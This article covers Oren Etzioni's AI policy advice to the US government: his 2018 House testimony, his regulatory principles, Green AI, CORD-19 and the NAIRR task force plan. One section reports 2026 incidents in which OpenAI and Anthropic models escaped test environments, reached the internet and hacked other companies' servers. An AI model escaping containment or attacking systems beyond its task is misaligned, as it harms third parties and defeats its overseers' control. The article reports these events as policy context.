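# Oren Etzioni's advice to the US government on AI, including the National AI Research Resource Task Force

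## Etzioni's government roles and what they allowed him to do

Oren Etzioni is an American computer scientist who has advised the US government on artificial intelligence (AI). In February 2018 he testified before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives, and from June 2021 to January 2023 he served on the National AI Research Resource Task Force. The task force wrote a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared infrastructure that would give researchers and students across the United States computing power, data, software and training. Etzioni could argue for his views in his own name before Congress and as one of twelve members on the task force, but neither role gave him power to make rules or spend public money.

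Etzioni joined the University of Washington in 1991 and taught computer science there for more than two decades. He also founded companies, including Farecast, which predicted air fares and which Microsoft later bought. In September 2013, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen hired him to run the new Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. The job meant that he was done founding companies, according to Xconomy's *Paul Allen Hires Oren Etzioni for New Artificial Intelligence Push*, a news report from that month, but he later co-founded Vercept, an AI start-up that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acquired in February 2026. He also founded TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that ran an online detector for political deepfakes (convincing AI-generated fakes of real people) and announced in January 2025 that it would shut the service down.

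Etzioni had ties to investors before he had any government role. He became a venture partner at the investment firm Madrona Venture Group in 2000, according to AI2's biography of him, *Oren Etzioni*. He was therefore leading a non-profit while a partner in a venture firm, both when he testified and when he joined the task force. The Allen School's page on him, *Oren Etzioni, Professor Emeritus*, still lists the Madrona position, along with a technical directorship at the AI2 Incubator.

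### The roles in date order

Public documents confirm that the federal government sought Etzioni's advice three times. He was chief executive of Ai2 each time, and only the last involved a formal appointment.

Etzioni's earliest role was as an invited speaker. In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, co-hosted four public workshops on AI. The first took place at the University of Washington's law school on 24 May, and the university's *UW to host first of four White House public workshops* (2016) listed Etzioni as giving an overview of the state of the technology. MIT Technology Review's *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016) reported that he argued in his keynote that AI systems worked well only on tidy problems such as board games and highway driving. He thought it was far too early to talk about regulating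 AI, but he insisted that people answer for what their machines do: "'My robot did it' is not an excuse." Ed Felten, then the White House deputy chief technology officer, took a similar view on timing, telling the same workshop that the government was nowhere near broad regulation of AI.

Less than two years later, on 14 February 2018, Etzioni testified before the House Subcommittee on Information Technology and proposed ways to regulate particular uses of AI. Testifying did not give him a government office, and his role as a witness ended with the hearing.

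On 10 June 2021, the White House announced the twelve members of the task force and listed Etzioni under Ai2. He stepped down as Ai2's chief executive on 30 September 2022, while the task force was still at work, but remained an adviser and board member.

Etzioni has also written many commentaries addressed to governments, which have no official standing. Ai2's list of his press and commentary includes "How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence" in *The New York Times* in 2017 and a piece on an international AI treaty in *The Hill* in 2019. *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark* (Etzioni, 2026) describes a debate in which he and Tegmark, a professor at MIT, both held that corporate self-regulation will not work. *$137M spent on AI-generated midterm ads* (Etzioni, 2026), published two weeks later, proposes that a political ad showing someone who did not agree to it must carry a plain-language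 label or not air. Both are columns for GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site.

Etzioni did not appear at two House hearings on deepfakes, a subject on which one might expect Congress to have invited him later. On 8 November 2023 the U.S. House of Representatives heard from an executive of Truepic, the director of WITNESS, a computer scientist and a law professor. The U.S. House of Representatives (2024) lists the witnesses for 12 March 2024 as the parent of a New Jersey high-school student, an official of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a trade association's lawyer and another law professor. These lists would not show any private briefings he may have given to legislators or their staff.

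### What a witness can do

A congressional hearing lets a witness put a complete argument on the record under his own name. At the hearing transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018), the subcommittee chairman, Texas Republican Will Hurd, swore in four witnesses, including Etzioni. He asked each to speak for no more than five minutes, to leave time for questions, and promised to put their written statements into the record in full. Witnesses put the detail in those written statements. Etzioni's takes up about twelve pages of the printed volume, compared with about two for his spoken statement.

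The other witnesses were Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel, Ian Buck of NVIDIA and Charles Isbell of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Intel and NVIDIA sell the chips that AI runs on, so Etzioni and Isbell were the only witnesses who did not speak for a hardware company. Six of the subcommittee's twelve members attended, along with one representative from outside it.

Hurd planned this hearing as the first of three. Government agencies would testify in March on their own use of AI, and a session in April would cover the proper roles of the public and private sectors. Hurd said he wanted the series to give a clear idea of what the United States needed to do to remain the world leader in AI. Etzioni was there to inform legislators who might write a bill. The subcommittee had no bill before it for him to support or oppose, and a hearing does not commit Congress to act.

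### Why Congress created the task force

The task force originated in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of the annual defence authorisation act and which became law in January 2021. Concern about unequal access to data and computing power lay behind this part of the law. Much AI research needed amounts that few people had outside rich technology companies and universities, as the heads of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and OSTP explain in the letter that opens the NAIRR Task Force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). NSF is the main federal funder of academic computer science.

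Congress put two questions to the task force: whether a shared national resource was feasible and advisable, and how the government should set it up and sustain it. It also fixed the contents of the plan under nine headings. These covered:

- goals and measures of success
- ownership and administration
- governance
- technical capabilities
- barriers to the use of government datasets
- security
- privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
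- long-term funding
- the duties of each agency, with milestones

This charge did not cover the regulation of AI in general, which Etzioni had discussed before Congress. The same law provided for a separate National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president on wider questions such as competitiveness, the workforce and AI ethics.

The law also required the co-chairs to select twelve technical experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations. In their September 2021 slides, *National AI Research Resource Task Force*, Parker and Gianchandani sort the members as follows.

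| Government | Universities | Private organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Lynne Parker, OSTP (co-chair) | Julia Lane, New York University | Daniela Braga, DefinedCrowd |
| Erwin Gianchandani, NSF (co-chair) | Fei-Fei Li, Stanford University | Mark Dean, formerly IBM |
| Frederick Streitz, Department of Energy | Michael Norman, University of California, San Diego | Oren Etzioni, Ai2 |
| Elham Tabassi, National Institute of Standards and Technology | Dan Stanzione, University of Texas at Austin | Andrew Moore, Google Cloud |

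So Etzioni held one of the private seats, as did a Google executive, although Ai2 is a non-profit that does research much as a university department does. Manish Parashar of NSF replaced Gianchandani as co-chair in October 2021, and Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the White House replaced Parker, the other co-chair, in August 2022, so fourteen people in all held the twelve seats.

### How the task force worked

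The task force was legally a federal advisory committee, a group of outside and government experts that advises agencies in public meetings but cannot make decisions or spend money. According to its final report, the members would not carry out its recommendations or help run a future NAIRR, and the task force would disband within 90 days of submitting its plan. Congress and the agencies could then accept the plan, change it or ignore it. Only Congress could grant the money, which the plan estimated at $2.6 billion over six years.

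The members held eleven public meetings, all online, between 28 July 2021 and 13 January 2023. Small working groups did much of the preparation between meetings. Parker and Gianchandani scheduled the groups to start with governance and computing resources, move on to data, the user interface, educational tools and facilities for testing AI, and finish with security, civil rights and the technical integration of the parts. Etzioni belonged to a working group of four.

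The law required the task force to consult many parties, including the Department of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence, industry, universities, and civil and disability rights organisations. The members engaged with 65 experts in total. Panels at the public meetings included computing directors from historically Black universities, critics of algorithmic bias, and officials from France, Japan, Brazil and other countries with similar plans.

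There were also two formal requests for public comment. The first, on the design of the NAIRR, drew 84 responses between July and October 2021. The second, on how to carry out the interim report, ran from 25 May to 30 June 2022 and drew 24 responses (the final report elsewhere gives 23). The general public showed little interest. The organisers set aside two hours for an online listening session in June 2022, but 48 people attended, eight spoke, and it ended after about 55 minutes.

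The members voted on the interim report on 20 May 2022. They discussed the final report in October and voted on it on 13 January 2023, about two months after the date in the original announcement.

### How much the record shows about one member

The hearing transcript names each speaker, and Etzioni signed his written statement, so it is clear what he advised. It is harder to establish whether any legislator acted on his advice.

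By contrast, the task force's advice reached the president and Congress as a finished plan, but little in the published accounts connects any part of it to Etzioni. In its account of the first meeting, the White House names the two co-chairs and attributes everything else to "members". Its later summaries do the same. According to the White House's *Readout of the Fourth National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2021), the task force "reached consensus" on how the NAIRR should handle data. The White House's *Readout of the Sixth National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2022) records that members answered questions from the public but does not identify them. Since the meetings were open, minutes or recordings could reveal more than these summaries.

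The final report openly records a division in one place, where the task force recommends "by majority opinion" that NSF be the agency to house the NAIRR. At least one member therefore did not join the recommendation, but the report does not name the minority or show which side Etzioni took. Twelve staff and contributors, credited in an appendix, also worked on the text alongside the members. Most were from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the government.

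A match between a recommendation and what Etzioni had argued before is weak evidence that he was responsible for it. Colleagues, invited experts and dozens of commenters had the chance to press the same points, and some of these ideas were common among AI researchers by 2021. He probably agreed with the recommendations that match his earlier views, but showing that he was responsible for one would take a draft, a recorded exchange or the word of another member. Authorship by his working group is better evidence because it narrows the field from twelve people to four, though it still does not single him out.

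Other sources that might have recorded his view add little. Ai2's list of his press and commentary runs to June 2022, a year into his service, and has no item about the task force. Google and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which employed or were led by fellow members, both answered the first request for comment, so what they wanted from the NAIRR is public. Ai2 did not respond to either request.

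## His testimony to Congress on how to regulate AI

Etzioni told the House subcommittee in February 2018 that Congress should regulate particular applications of AI and leave AI research alone. He offered five principles for such rules and advised against a law requiring AI systems to be transparent. He also said human-level machine intelligence was at least 20 to 25 years away, which was part of his argument for restraint.

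After a short summary, *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni* (Etzioni, 2018) repeats almost word for word a lecture he had given at Stevens Institute of Technology four months earlier, published as *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (Etzioni, 2017). The statement to Congress still includes his request for a show of hands and his remark that he was facing "a techy crowd".

### Regulating applications and leaving the field alone

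Etzioni thought AI was too hard to define for one law to cover all of it. He asked the subcommittee, "Where does software stop and AI begin?" and whether Google was an AI system. The field was also moving fast, and China had declared that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned in his written statement that the United States would slow down "at our peril". Because of this competition, he rejected both a moratorium on AI and Bill Gates's idea of a tax on robots.

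A regulator who deals with one application of AI only has to define that application, such as a car or a toy. Etzioni wanted federal rules for self-driving cars because cities and states were already writing their own, and he expected the resulting patchwork to be confusing. He also wanted limits on what a talking Barbie doll could learn from a child and pass on. In his written statement, he also included robots in workplaces and homes.

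Congress and federal agencies had already begun to address both of his main examples. In September 2017, the House had passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from setting their own performance standards for self-driving cars, but the Senate never passed it. A 1998 law already required online services to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13, and the Federal Trade Commission had made clear in 2017 that the law covered internet-connected toys.

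He had made the same argument in the summer of 2017 in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, written with his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, and published in Issues in Science and Technology. They argued that limiting AI as a field would lead to deaths, since AI programs already helped to detect cancer and prevent aircraft collisions. They made an exception for weapons that choose their own targets, saying that a pause in developing them "seems sensible". *Eyes on AI*, a reply in the same publication, agreed that distant existential risks did not justify regulating all AI development, but objected that the Etzionis gave the false impression that AI would need very little regulation.

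Timing is a further difficulty, because regulators usually can't write a rule for an application until it exists. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017) noted in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* that governments typically regulate an industry after something has gone wrong, and that AI was developing so quickly that many people would rather not wait. Etzioni addressed this problem in *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, a December 2018 article in *Communications of the ACM*. He thought a single new AI regulator would probably be unworkable. He said existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission should write the rules for their own areas, and that society should spot harmful applications that had no regulator early and assign one.

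His approach works best when each AI system has one job, as most did in 2018. A general-purpose model can both tutor a child and write software, so no single agency is the natural one to regulate it. In GeekWire's *NY Times vs. Microsoft, plus Oren Etzioni on AI in 2023*, Etzioni said that AI "used to be narrow" and that the arrival of general tools had surprised the field.

### The five principles

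Etzioni first set out most of his principles in a September 2017 *New York Times* article, which The Community Voice reprinted as *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He offered three rules as a more concrete alternative to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people without defining harm. He changed his list twice over the next fifteen months.

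| Principle | Article, September 2017 | Testimony, February 2018 | Article, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Stated alongside the three rules | Included | Absent |
| No AI weapons | Stated alongside the three rules | Discussed, but not a principle | Included |
| Human responsibility | Included | Included | Included |
| Disclosure that a system is AI | Included | Included | Included |
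| Privacy | Included | Included | Included |
| No amplified bias | Absent | Included | Included |

Etzioni recommended that every AI system have an "impregnable" off switch, so that people can stop it even if it resists, as HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He did not say who would hold the switch or how a regulator would test it. These details matter because turning off one machine does not stop a program that has copied itself to others, as the computer virus in his own example does.

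Etzioni argued that an AI system should be subject to all the laws that apply to the person operating it. If his AI car hits another car, he cannot blame the car. In the 2017 article he went further and proposed changing the common law so that owners could not plead that their system did something they "couldn't understand or anticipate". That would be a large change, because negligence cases often depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. In the summary in his testimony, he more cautiously asked for clear responsibility, "if not liability". By December 2018 he was saying that the owner of a driverless car is initially responsible for a crash, but that the manufacturer shares responsibility if a defect contributed.

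Etzioni argued that an AI system should say that it is not human. His 2017 examples included Jill Watson, a teaching assistant program at Georgia Tech that fooled the students. At the hearing he went further and suggested an "AI inside" label, modelled on Intel's advertising, wherever AI was in use. He conceded that such a rule would reach only "homegrown" bots.

Intel's Amir Khosrowshahi disagreed. He said California required so many cancer warnings, even for coffee, that people learned nothing from them, and that AI labels could become just as uninformative. His objection counts against labeling every product that contains AI, especially now that so much software does. It is much weaker against Etzioni's original rule, which requires a bot to identify itself to anyone who might mistake it for a person.

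Etzioni's privacy rule was that an AI system should not keep or disclose confidential information without explicit approval from its source. He gave smart speakers and Roomba vacuum cleaners as examples. Roombas map the homes they clean, and he said their manufacturer had considered selling the maps. He later called the rule "a fairly radical departure" from US policy and said it would need new legislation.

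The rule would also be hard to apply. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an unpublished letter to the *Times*, Hibbard (2017) objected that people will want AI to know all about them and the people they deal with, because much of its benefit depends on that knowledge. If someone tells an assistant about a friend's illness, the rule does not make clear whose approval is needed. At the hearing, Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech thought AI was the secondary problem. He said people's phones and watches constantly give away data, and fast computers merely make the connections.

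**Bias.** Etzioni added this principle after the 2017 article, which he said omitted it partly for lack of space. A learning program can exaggerate the patterns it finds in past decisions. If lenders turned down one group somewhat more often, a program trained on their records may turn that group down more often still. His statement mentions a prize-winning paper by an Ai2 researcher on preventing such amplification, almost certainly Zhao and colleagues' *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). In their training images, cooking was 33% more likely to involve women than men, and the trained model widened the gap to 68%. Their correction reduced amplification by 40 to 48%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

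The principle forbids AI systems from making bias worse, so a system could comply while being as biased as the people it replaces. Etzioni defended this kind of standard at the hearing. He said that human judges are biased too, that anyone who insists on bias-free technology will fail, and that the aim should be systems "better than what we have today".

### Should the law require transparency?

Representative Robin Kelly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, opened the hearing with an example of hidden bias. The news organisation ProPublica had found that software some judges used to predict reoffending wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. To address such bias, Isbell said people should be able to inspect an algorithm, see what kind of data it learned from and get reasons for its decisions. A doctor would want to know, for instance, that a program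 for detecting heart attacks had learned mostly from men.

Etzioni also wanted transparent systems, but he thought requiring them by law would be a mistake. He asked the subcommittee members to imagine two systems for diagnosing patients, one transparent and 80% accurate, the other opaque and 99% accurate, and to say which they would want for their own child. Among 1,000 patients, a law that ruled out the opaque system would increase the number of wrong diagnoses from 10 to 200.

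The arithmetic is right, but accuracy alone is a poor guide to a medical test. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 patients have the disease. A program that labels everyone healthy is also 99% accurate, but it misses every sick patient. A high score can also mislead in subtler ways. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a program that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. They were less likely to die because hospitals gave them intensive care. A hospital that trusted the program might have sent them home instead. The researchers caught the mistake because they could read what a simpler model had learned from the same data.

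Etzioni's example also assumes that transparency reduces accuracy. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that it often does not. Her main case is COMPAS, the software ProPublica had investigated. A few readable rules based on age, sex and number of past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, offer the explanation that when many different models do about equally well on a problem, a simple one is likely to be among them.

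This evidence is strongest for data that fit in a table, such as criminal records or loan applications. For raw images and language, the most accurate systems are usually large neural networks that nobody can fully explain, so Etzioni's dilemma can be real there. Rudin suggests avoiding it by banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performs as well. Etzioni's 99% system would then stay legal until someone built an equally accurate interpretable one. His argument works against a blunt mandate, but the subcommittee heard no alternative except having no mandate.

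He soon departed from this position. In his December 2018 article, he wrote that AI "must be accountable, interpretable, and transparent" so that people can understand its decisions. He may have meant this as a goal rather than a legal duty, but the article is about what regulation should achieve, and it does not mention the 80% and 99% systems. In 2019 he argued in *Wired* for automatic audits of high-stakes AI decisions. This proposal fits his testimony better, because an audit can test how a system treats different people without requiring anyone to explain its inner workings.

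### Intelligence, autonomy and superintelligence

In his written statement, Etzioni called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "over-hyped". He mainly argued that intelligence, or how well a system performs a task, is separate from autonomy, its freedom to act without a person deciding. He joked that teenagers drinking on a Saturday night have plenty of autonomy but little intelligence. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, had intelligence but little autonomy, because it could choose a move but could not decide to play another game. Computer viruses are not intelligent, but they are dangerous because they spread by themselves. He said that greater intelligence in weapons might even spare civilians, and that the danger lay in letting a machine decide to kill.

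Events in 2026 have tested this argument. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of closed test environments, reached the internet and hacked other companies' servers, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026). PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on a company, though no one had told them to attack it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed rogue agents, while Anthropic blamed human error involving an evaluation partner. In September, Anthropic's fuller assessment found that its models had been told they were in a simulation, discounted evidence that the systems were real, and pursued their tasks recklessly.

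Part of Etzioni's argument holds up well, because the harm came from what the models were free to do. People had given them tools and, in Anthropic's case, had mistakenly given them an internet connection. The models also did not need motives of their own to cause harm. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos explains that a model will pursue its assigned goal by any available means unless its developers train it otherwise. Etzioni had described the same kind of failure in his testimony, using the example of an imaginary assistant that frees up disk space by deleting the only copies of his work.

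But intelligence and autonomy have turned out to be less separate than he told Congress. A strong model can sometimes hack its way out of a test environment that would contain a weak one, so greater ability can itself produce greater autonomy. People also hand more work to systems that do it well. In a March 2026 GeekWire interview, *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, Etzioni says that closing the gap between AI that talks and AI that acts defines the present moment.

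The incidents also show a gap in regulating only applications. They happened during companies' internal tests, before any customer was involved, so rules for cars or toys would not have covered them. Etzioni's responsibility principle would have covered them, because it holds the operator responsible for the damage whether the cause was a rogue model or a careless engineer. In his October 2026 column on his debate with Max Tegmark, Etzioni reports that they disagreed over which of the two explained the OpenAI breakout, but agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need. That limit on autonomy follows from the distinction he drew in 2018.

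### How his forecasts have fared

Representative Thomas Massie asked all four witnesses when AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. Khosrowshahi said more than 20 years and Ian Buck of NVIDIA said decades. Etzioni called the test a measure of "human gullibility" and expected machines to pass it much sooner. He said true human-level intelligence was 20 to 25 years away or more, "effectively beyond the foreseeable future".

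Etzioni was right about the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine and then pick the human. People picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular character, and 36% when they didn't. The character made such a difference that his remark about gullibility looks fair too.

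His forecast pointed to human-level AI in 2038 at the earliest, which is still in the future. Many senior researchers held similar views at the time. A 2016 survey went to 193 fellows of the field's main US association. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 67% of respondents expected superintelligence, a higher bar than human-level AI, but only after more than 25 years.

The forecast now looks much too long. In support of it, he told Massie that a system able to work across many tasks without retraining would be "a major breakthrough" and that the field was very far from building one, but general-purpose chatbots could do this within about five years. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Those are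 mostly software tasks and do not cover everything a person can do. Altman expects AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, 2026), though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

Etzioni defended his position in 2020 in *MIT Technology Review*, where he proposed watching for "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was approaching. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that this plan depends on having ample time between the warning signs and the arrival of human-level AI. If progress is fast, governments that wait for the signs may have too little time to act.

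### Comparison with current law

Lawmakers have since adopted rules that resemble some of Etzioni's principles, though nothing shows that he influenced them. Disclosure rules are the most common. Since July 2019, California has barred people from using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or sway a vote. A second California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. The European Union's AI Act has a broader rule. From August 2026, developers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. All three laws are closer to his 2017 disclosure rule than to the "AI inside" label he suggested at the hearing.

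The AI Act also partly follows his central rule. It sets its strictest requirements for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and exempts systems built solely for scientific research. For those high-risk uses, however, it requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, and he advised Congress against that kind of mandate. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, in some cases until December 2027.

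Rules for developers of general-purpose models depart furthest from Etzioni's advice, because they apply regardless of how a model is used. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required these developers to document their models and summarise their training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Etzioni worried about the problem of defining AI, which both laws avoid by setting thresholds for the computing power used in training. Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence, but the thresholds can become outdated as training becomes more efficient.

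His complaint about a patchwork of state rules has grown into a national dispute about AI in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a single national framework. The order cannot repeal state laws, and it called for the framework to leave state child-safety rules in place, which could protect state rules on talking toys. Etzioni's testimony offers little support for the moratorium, because he wanted federal rules to replace state ones for self-driving cars, and the moratorium would have blocked state rules without adding federal ones.

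## The case for public computing power and open research data

Etzioni wanted the government to regulate AI sparingly but spend far more on AI research and make the results free to use. He argued for this himself at the 2018 hearing. In 2019 he co-wrote a paper on the rising cost of AI research, addressed to researchers rather than the government, and in 2020 Ai2 helped build a public collection of coronavirus papers. The task force later designed a shared resource that addresses some of the same problems, but all twelve members are responsible for that design.

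### How rising costs shut researchers out

Etzioni and three other researchers at Ai2 set out the cost problem in a position paper. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, used "Red AI" for research that buys better results with massive computing power. Green AI, by contrast, gets new results without increasing the computing cost, and ideally while reducing it. They estimated the cost of a result with a simple relation:

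Cost of a result ∝ E × D × H

E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of examples in the training data, and H is the number of tuning experiments, in which researchers train the model again with different settings. Suppose one example costs a hundredth of a cent to process and the dataset has 10 million examples. One training run then costs $1,000, and 50 tuning experiments cost $50,000. Halving all three cuts the total to an eighth, or $6,250.

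The relation leaves out the number of passes the model makes through the data, and in practice some settings increase the computation needed for each example. It is still useful because it includes tuning experiments, which researchers often fail to report. In one project, Google researchers trained more than 12,800 networks while searching for a better design.

Schwartz and colleagues cited an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grew 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018. The estimate compares record-setting systems, so it doesn't mean that the cost of an ordinary university project grew as much. But the best results were becoming too expensive for such projects to match. Ai2 trained its language model Grover on 256 specialised chips for two weeks, at an estimated cost of $25,000. Some estimates for XLNet, another language model of the time, reached $250,000.

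The extra computation often improved results only slightly. One well-known image-recognition model used almost 35% more computation per image than another but was only half a percentage point more accurate. Researchers used the extra computation anyway because the field rewarded accuracy. In a sample of 60 conference papers, between 75% and 90% of those at each conference aimed mainly to improve accuracy.

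According to the paper, these costs make it hard for academics and students to take part, especially in emerging economies. Its evidence is the prices themselves, which show that there was a barrier at the frontier but not how many researchers it stopped, and the paper has no survey of people who gave up. It proposes that researchers publish the amount of computation behind each result and that conferences give credit for efficiency, so that "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" could write a high-quality paper. The four authors called Green AI an option, not a mandate, and agreed that expensive research had been valuable. *Green AI* (2025), a review of the later literature, treats their definition as standard, although other writers have since added concerns such as water use.

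Under Etzioni, Ai2 supported the plan for a national research cloud. VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) lists it among more than 20 organisations behind the plan. *Green AI*, published in 2019, does not ask the government for computers. Its approach reduces the computing power that a good paper needs, while a public resource increases what a university can use. The two are compatible because efficient methods let researchers do more with a public budget, but a public resource could also encourage the heavy use of computing that the paper criticised.

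### Public money for neglected research

At the 2018 hearing, Representative Robin Kelly asked how much the government should invest each year in its science agencies. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Etzioni said that none of the witnesses was a budgeting expert, then suggested "much more than China", because the United States had a substantially larger economy. He did not know how much China spent, only that it was in the billions. Khosrowshahi of Intel was more specific, saying that spending $6 billion instead of $3 billion would be hugely effective.

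Hurd, the subcommittee's chairman, then asked which basic research companies would not do. Etzioni named three problems:

- common sense, such as knowing that people look both ways before they cross a street
- understanding natural language, which he said Alexa and Siri did very poorly
- systems that learn from less training data

Progress on the first two has been enormous. Today's general-purpose models hold long conversations and follow complicated written instructions. Researchers at Ai2 and the University of Washington devised HellaSwag, a test of common sense that involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 chose correctly 95.3% of the time, about as often as people do. The third problem is less settled. Models can now learn a new task from a few examples, but only after training on trillions of words, far more than anyone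 reads in a lifetime.

Etzioni was right that these problems mattered, but he underestimated how much companies would do about them. Companies made much of the progress, largely by using bigger models and more data, an approach he and his co-authors had called Red AI. This weakens the case for spending public money on those topics but strengthens the case for public computing power, because most universities could not afford the approach that worked.

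### Open articles and data

Hurd ended the hearing by asking which government datasets AI researchers should have. Khosrowshahi suggested weather data and Buck wanted health data. Etzioni wanted everybody, "human and machine", to have open access to the articles and data that taxpayers had paid for through agencies such as NSF. Journals kept much of this work behind paywalls, which he said was changing "way too slowly".

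A person can read a single article in almost any format, but a text-mining program needs thousands in a consistent format and permission to copy them, so removing paywalls is not enough to open research to machines. Ai2 had a direct interest in this because it runs Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers.

During the pandemic, Ai2 soon had a chance to show what such access could do. OSTP, the White House science office, requested a machine-readable collection of coronavirus research, according to *Call to Action to the Tech Community* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The White House also called on AI experts to develop text-mining tools that could help scientists answer urgent questions about the disease. CSET's *A Free, Open Resource for the Global AI Community* describes CSET as the leader of the effort. Ai2 did much of the technical work.

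Lo, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2020) explain in *CORD-19* how they built the COVID-19 Open Research Dataset. Etzioni was one of the 28 authors, who included people from Microsoft, IBM, the National Library of Medicine and other partners. The team gathered papers through Semantic Scholar and grouped records that shared an identifier. If two records matched on one identifier but conflicted on another, the team kept them separate, because a few duplicates do less harm than losing a unique paper. From each group they chose one main record, preferring those with a full document and the most permissive licence. They then converted the documents into structured text that a program could search, and used IBM's software to extract the tables.

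The first release, on 16 March 2020, held about 28,000 papers. By mid-June there were more than 140,000, and users had downloaded the dataset over 200,000 times. The collection had over 1 million articles at its last update in June 2022, according to *An Information Retrieval and Extraction Tool for Covid-19 Related Papers* (2024). Medical researchers used it to review the evidence on symptoms and existing drugs, and programmers built dozens of search tools on it. The downloads show demand, but it is much harder to trace a better treatment back to a dataset.

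Copyright limited what the team could share. In June 2020, only about half of the papers had full text, even though many publishers had opened their coronavirus articles for the emergency. Lo and colleagues note that many open-access licences let people read a paper but restrict republishing or commercially distributing it.

Federal rules have since moved closer to what Etzioni requested. A 2013 White House policy generally allowed a delay of up to a year before a funded article became free. On 25 August 2022, OSTP told agencies to end that delay by the end of 2025 and to open the data behind the articles, with exceptions for reasons such as privacy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, applies its no-delay rule to articles accepted from July 2025 onwards. OSTP also asked for machine-readable formats, but it let agencies decide which reuse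 rights to require. An article can therefore be free to read but unavailable for a collection like CORD-19. Many journals that make articles free recover the lost subscription income by charging authors.

### How the task force's resource would work

The NAIRR Task Force planned the resource mainly for US-based researchers, teachers and students at universities, non-profits, government agencies or federally funded laboratories. Start-ups and small businesses would qualify if they had won certain federal research grants. Researchers at other companies could have only limited access, for work in the public interest. Academic researchers would get priority. Etzioni's own institute, Ai2, would have qualified as a non-profit, so it stood to benefit.

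A user could obtain computing credits from a federal agency, often along with a research grant, or apply directly to the resource. Small requests, worth about $1,000 and enough for one class for a semester, would get an answer within two weeks. Expert panels would meet every three months to judge larger requests. Eligible users who needed more than their allocation might be able to buy extra time.

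The user would then sign in to a single portal and choose among machines in many places. An independent, non-government organisation would run the portal and coordinate the service, but not run all the hardware. Universities, federal laboratories and cloud companies would supply the computing, and a committee of federal agencies would select these suppliers. The members wanted at least 18 suppliers of computing, data and other services once the resource was fully operating. They also wanted at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns.

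The task force proposed an opening stage with 48 to 60 million hours a year on machines with four graphics processors each. That would be enough to give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each, or to give 25,000 people the same allowance and let up to 40 teams work at the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Full capacity would be three times as large. The task force expected to reach it near the end of the second year, which is hard to reconcile with its plan to buy the capacity in three rounds, two years apart.

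Training data can run to many terabytes, so the task force wanted to keep large datasets beside the machines that process them. Moving 10 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours, even at full speed. The resource would store data at supercomputing centres and also use data that agencies already keep in commercial clouds. NIH, for example, had more than 36 petabytes (36,000 terabytes) of genetic data in two such clouds. A searchable catalogue would cover these collections and others that stay where they are, including some confidential ones.

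The resource would have two zones with different security rules.

| | NAIRR-Open | NAIRR-Secure |
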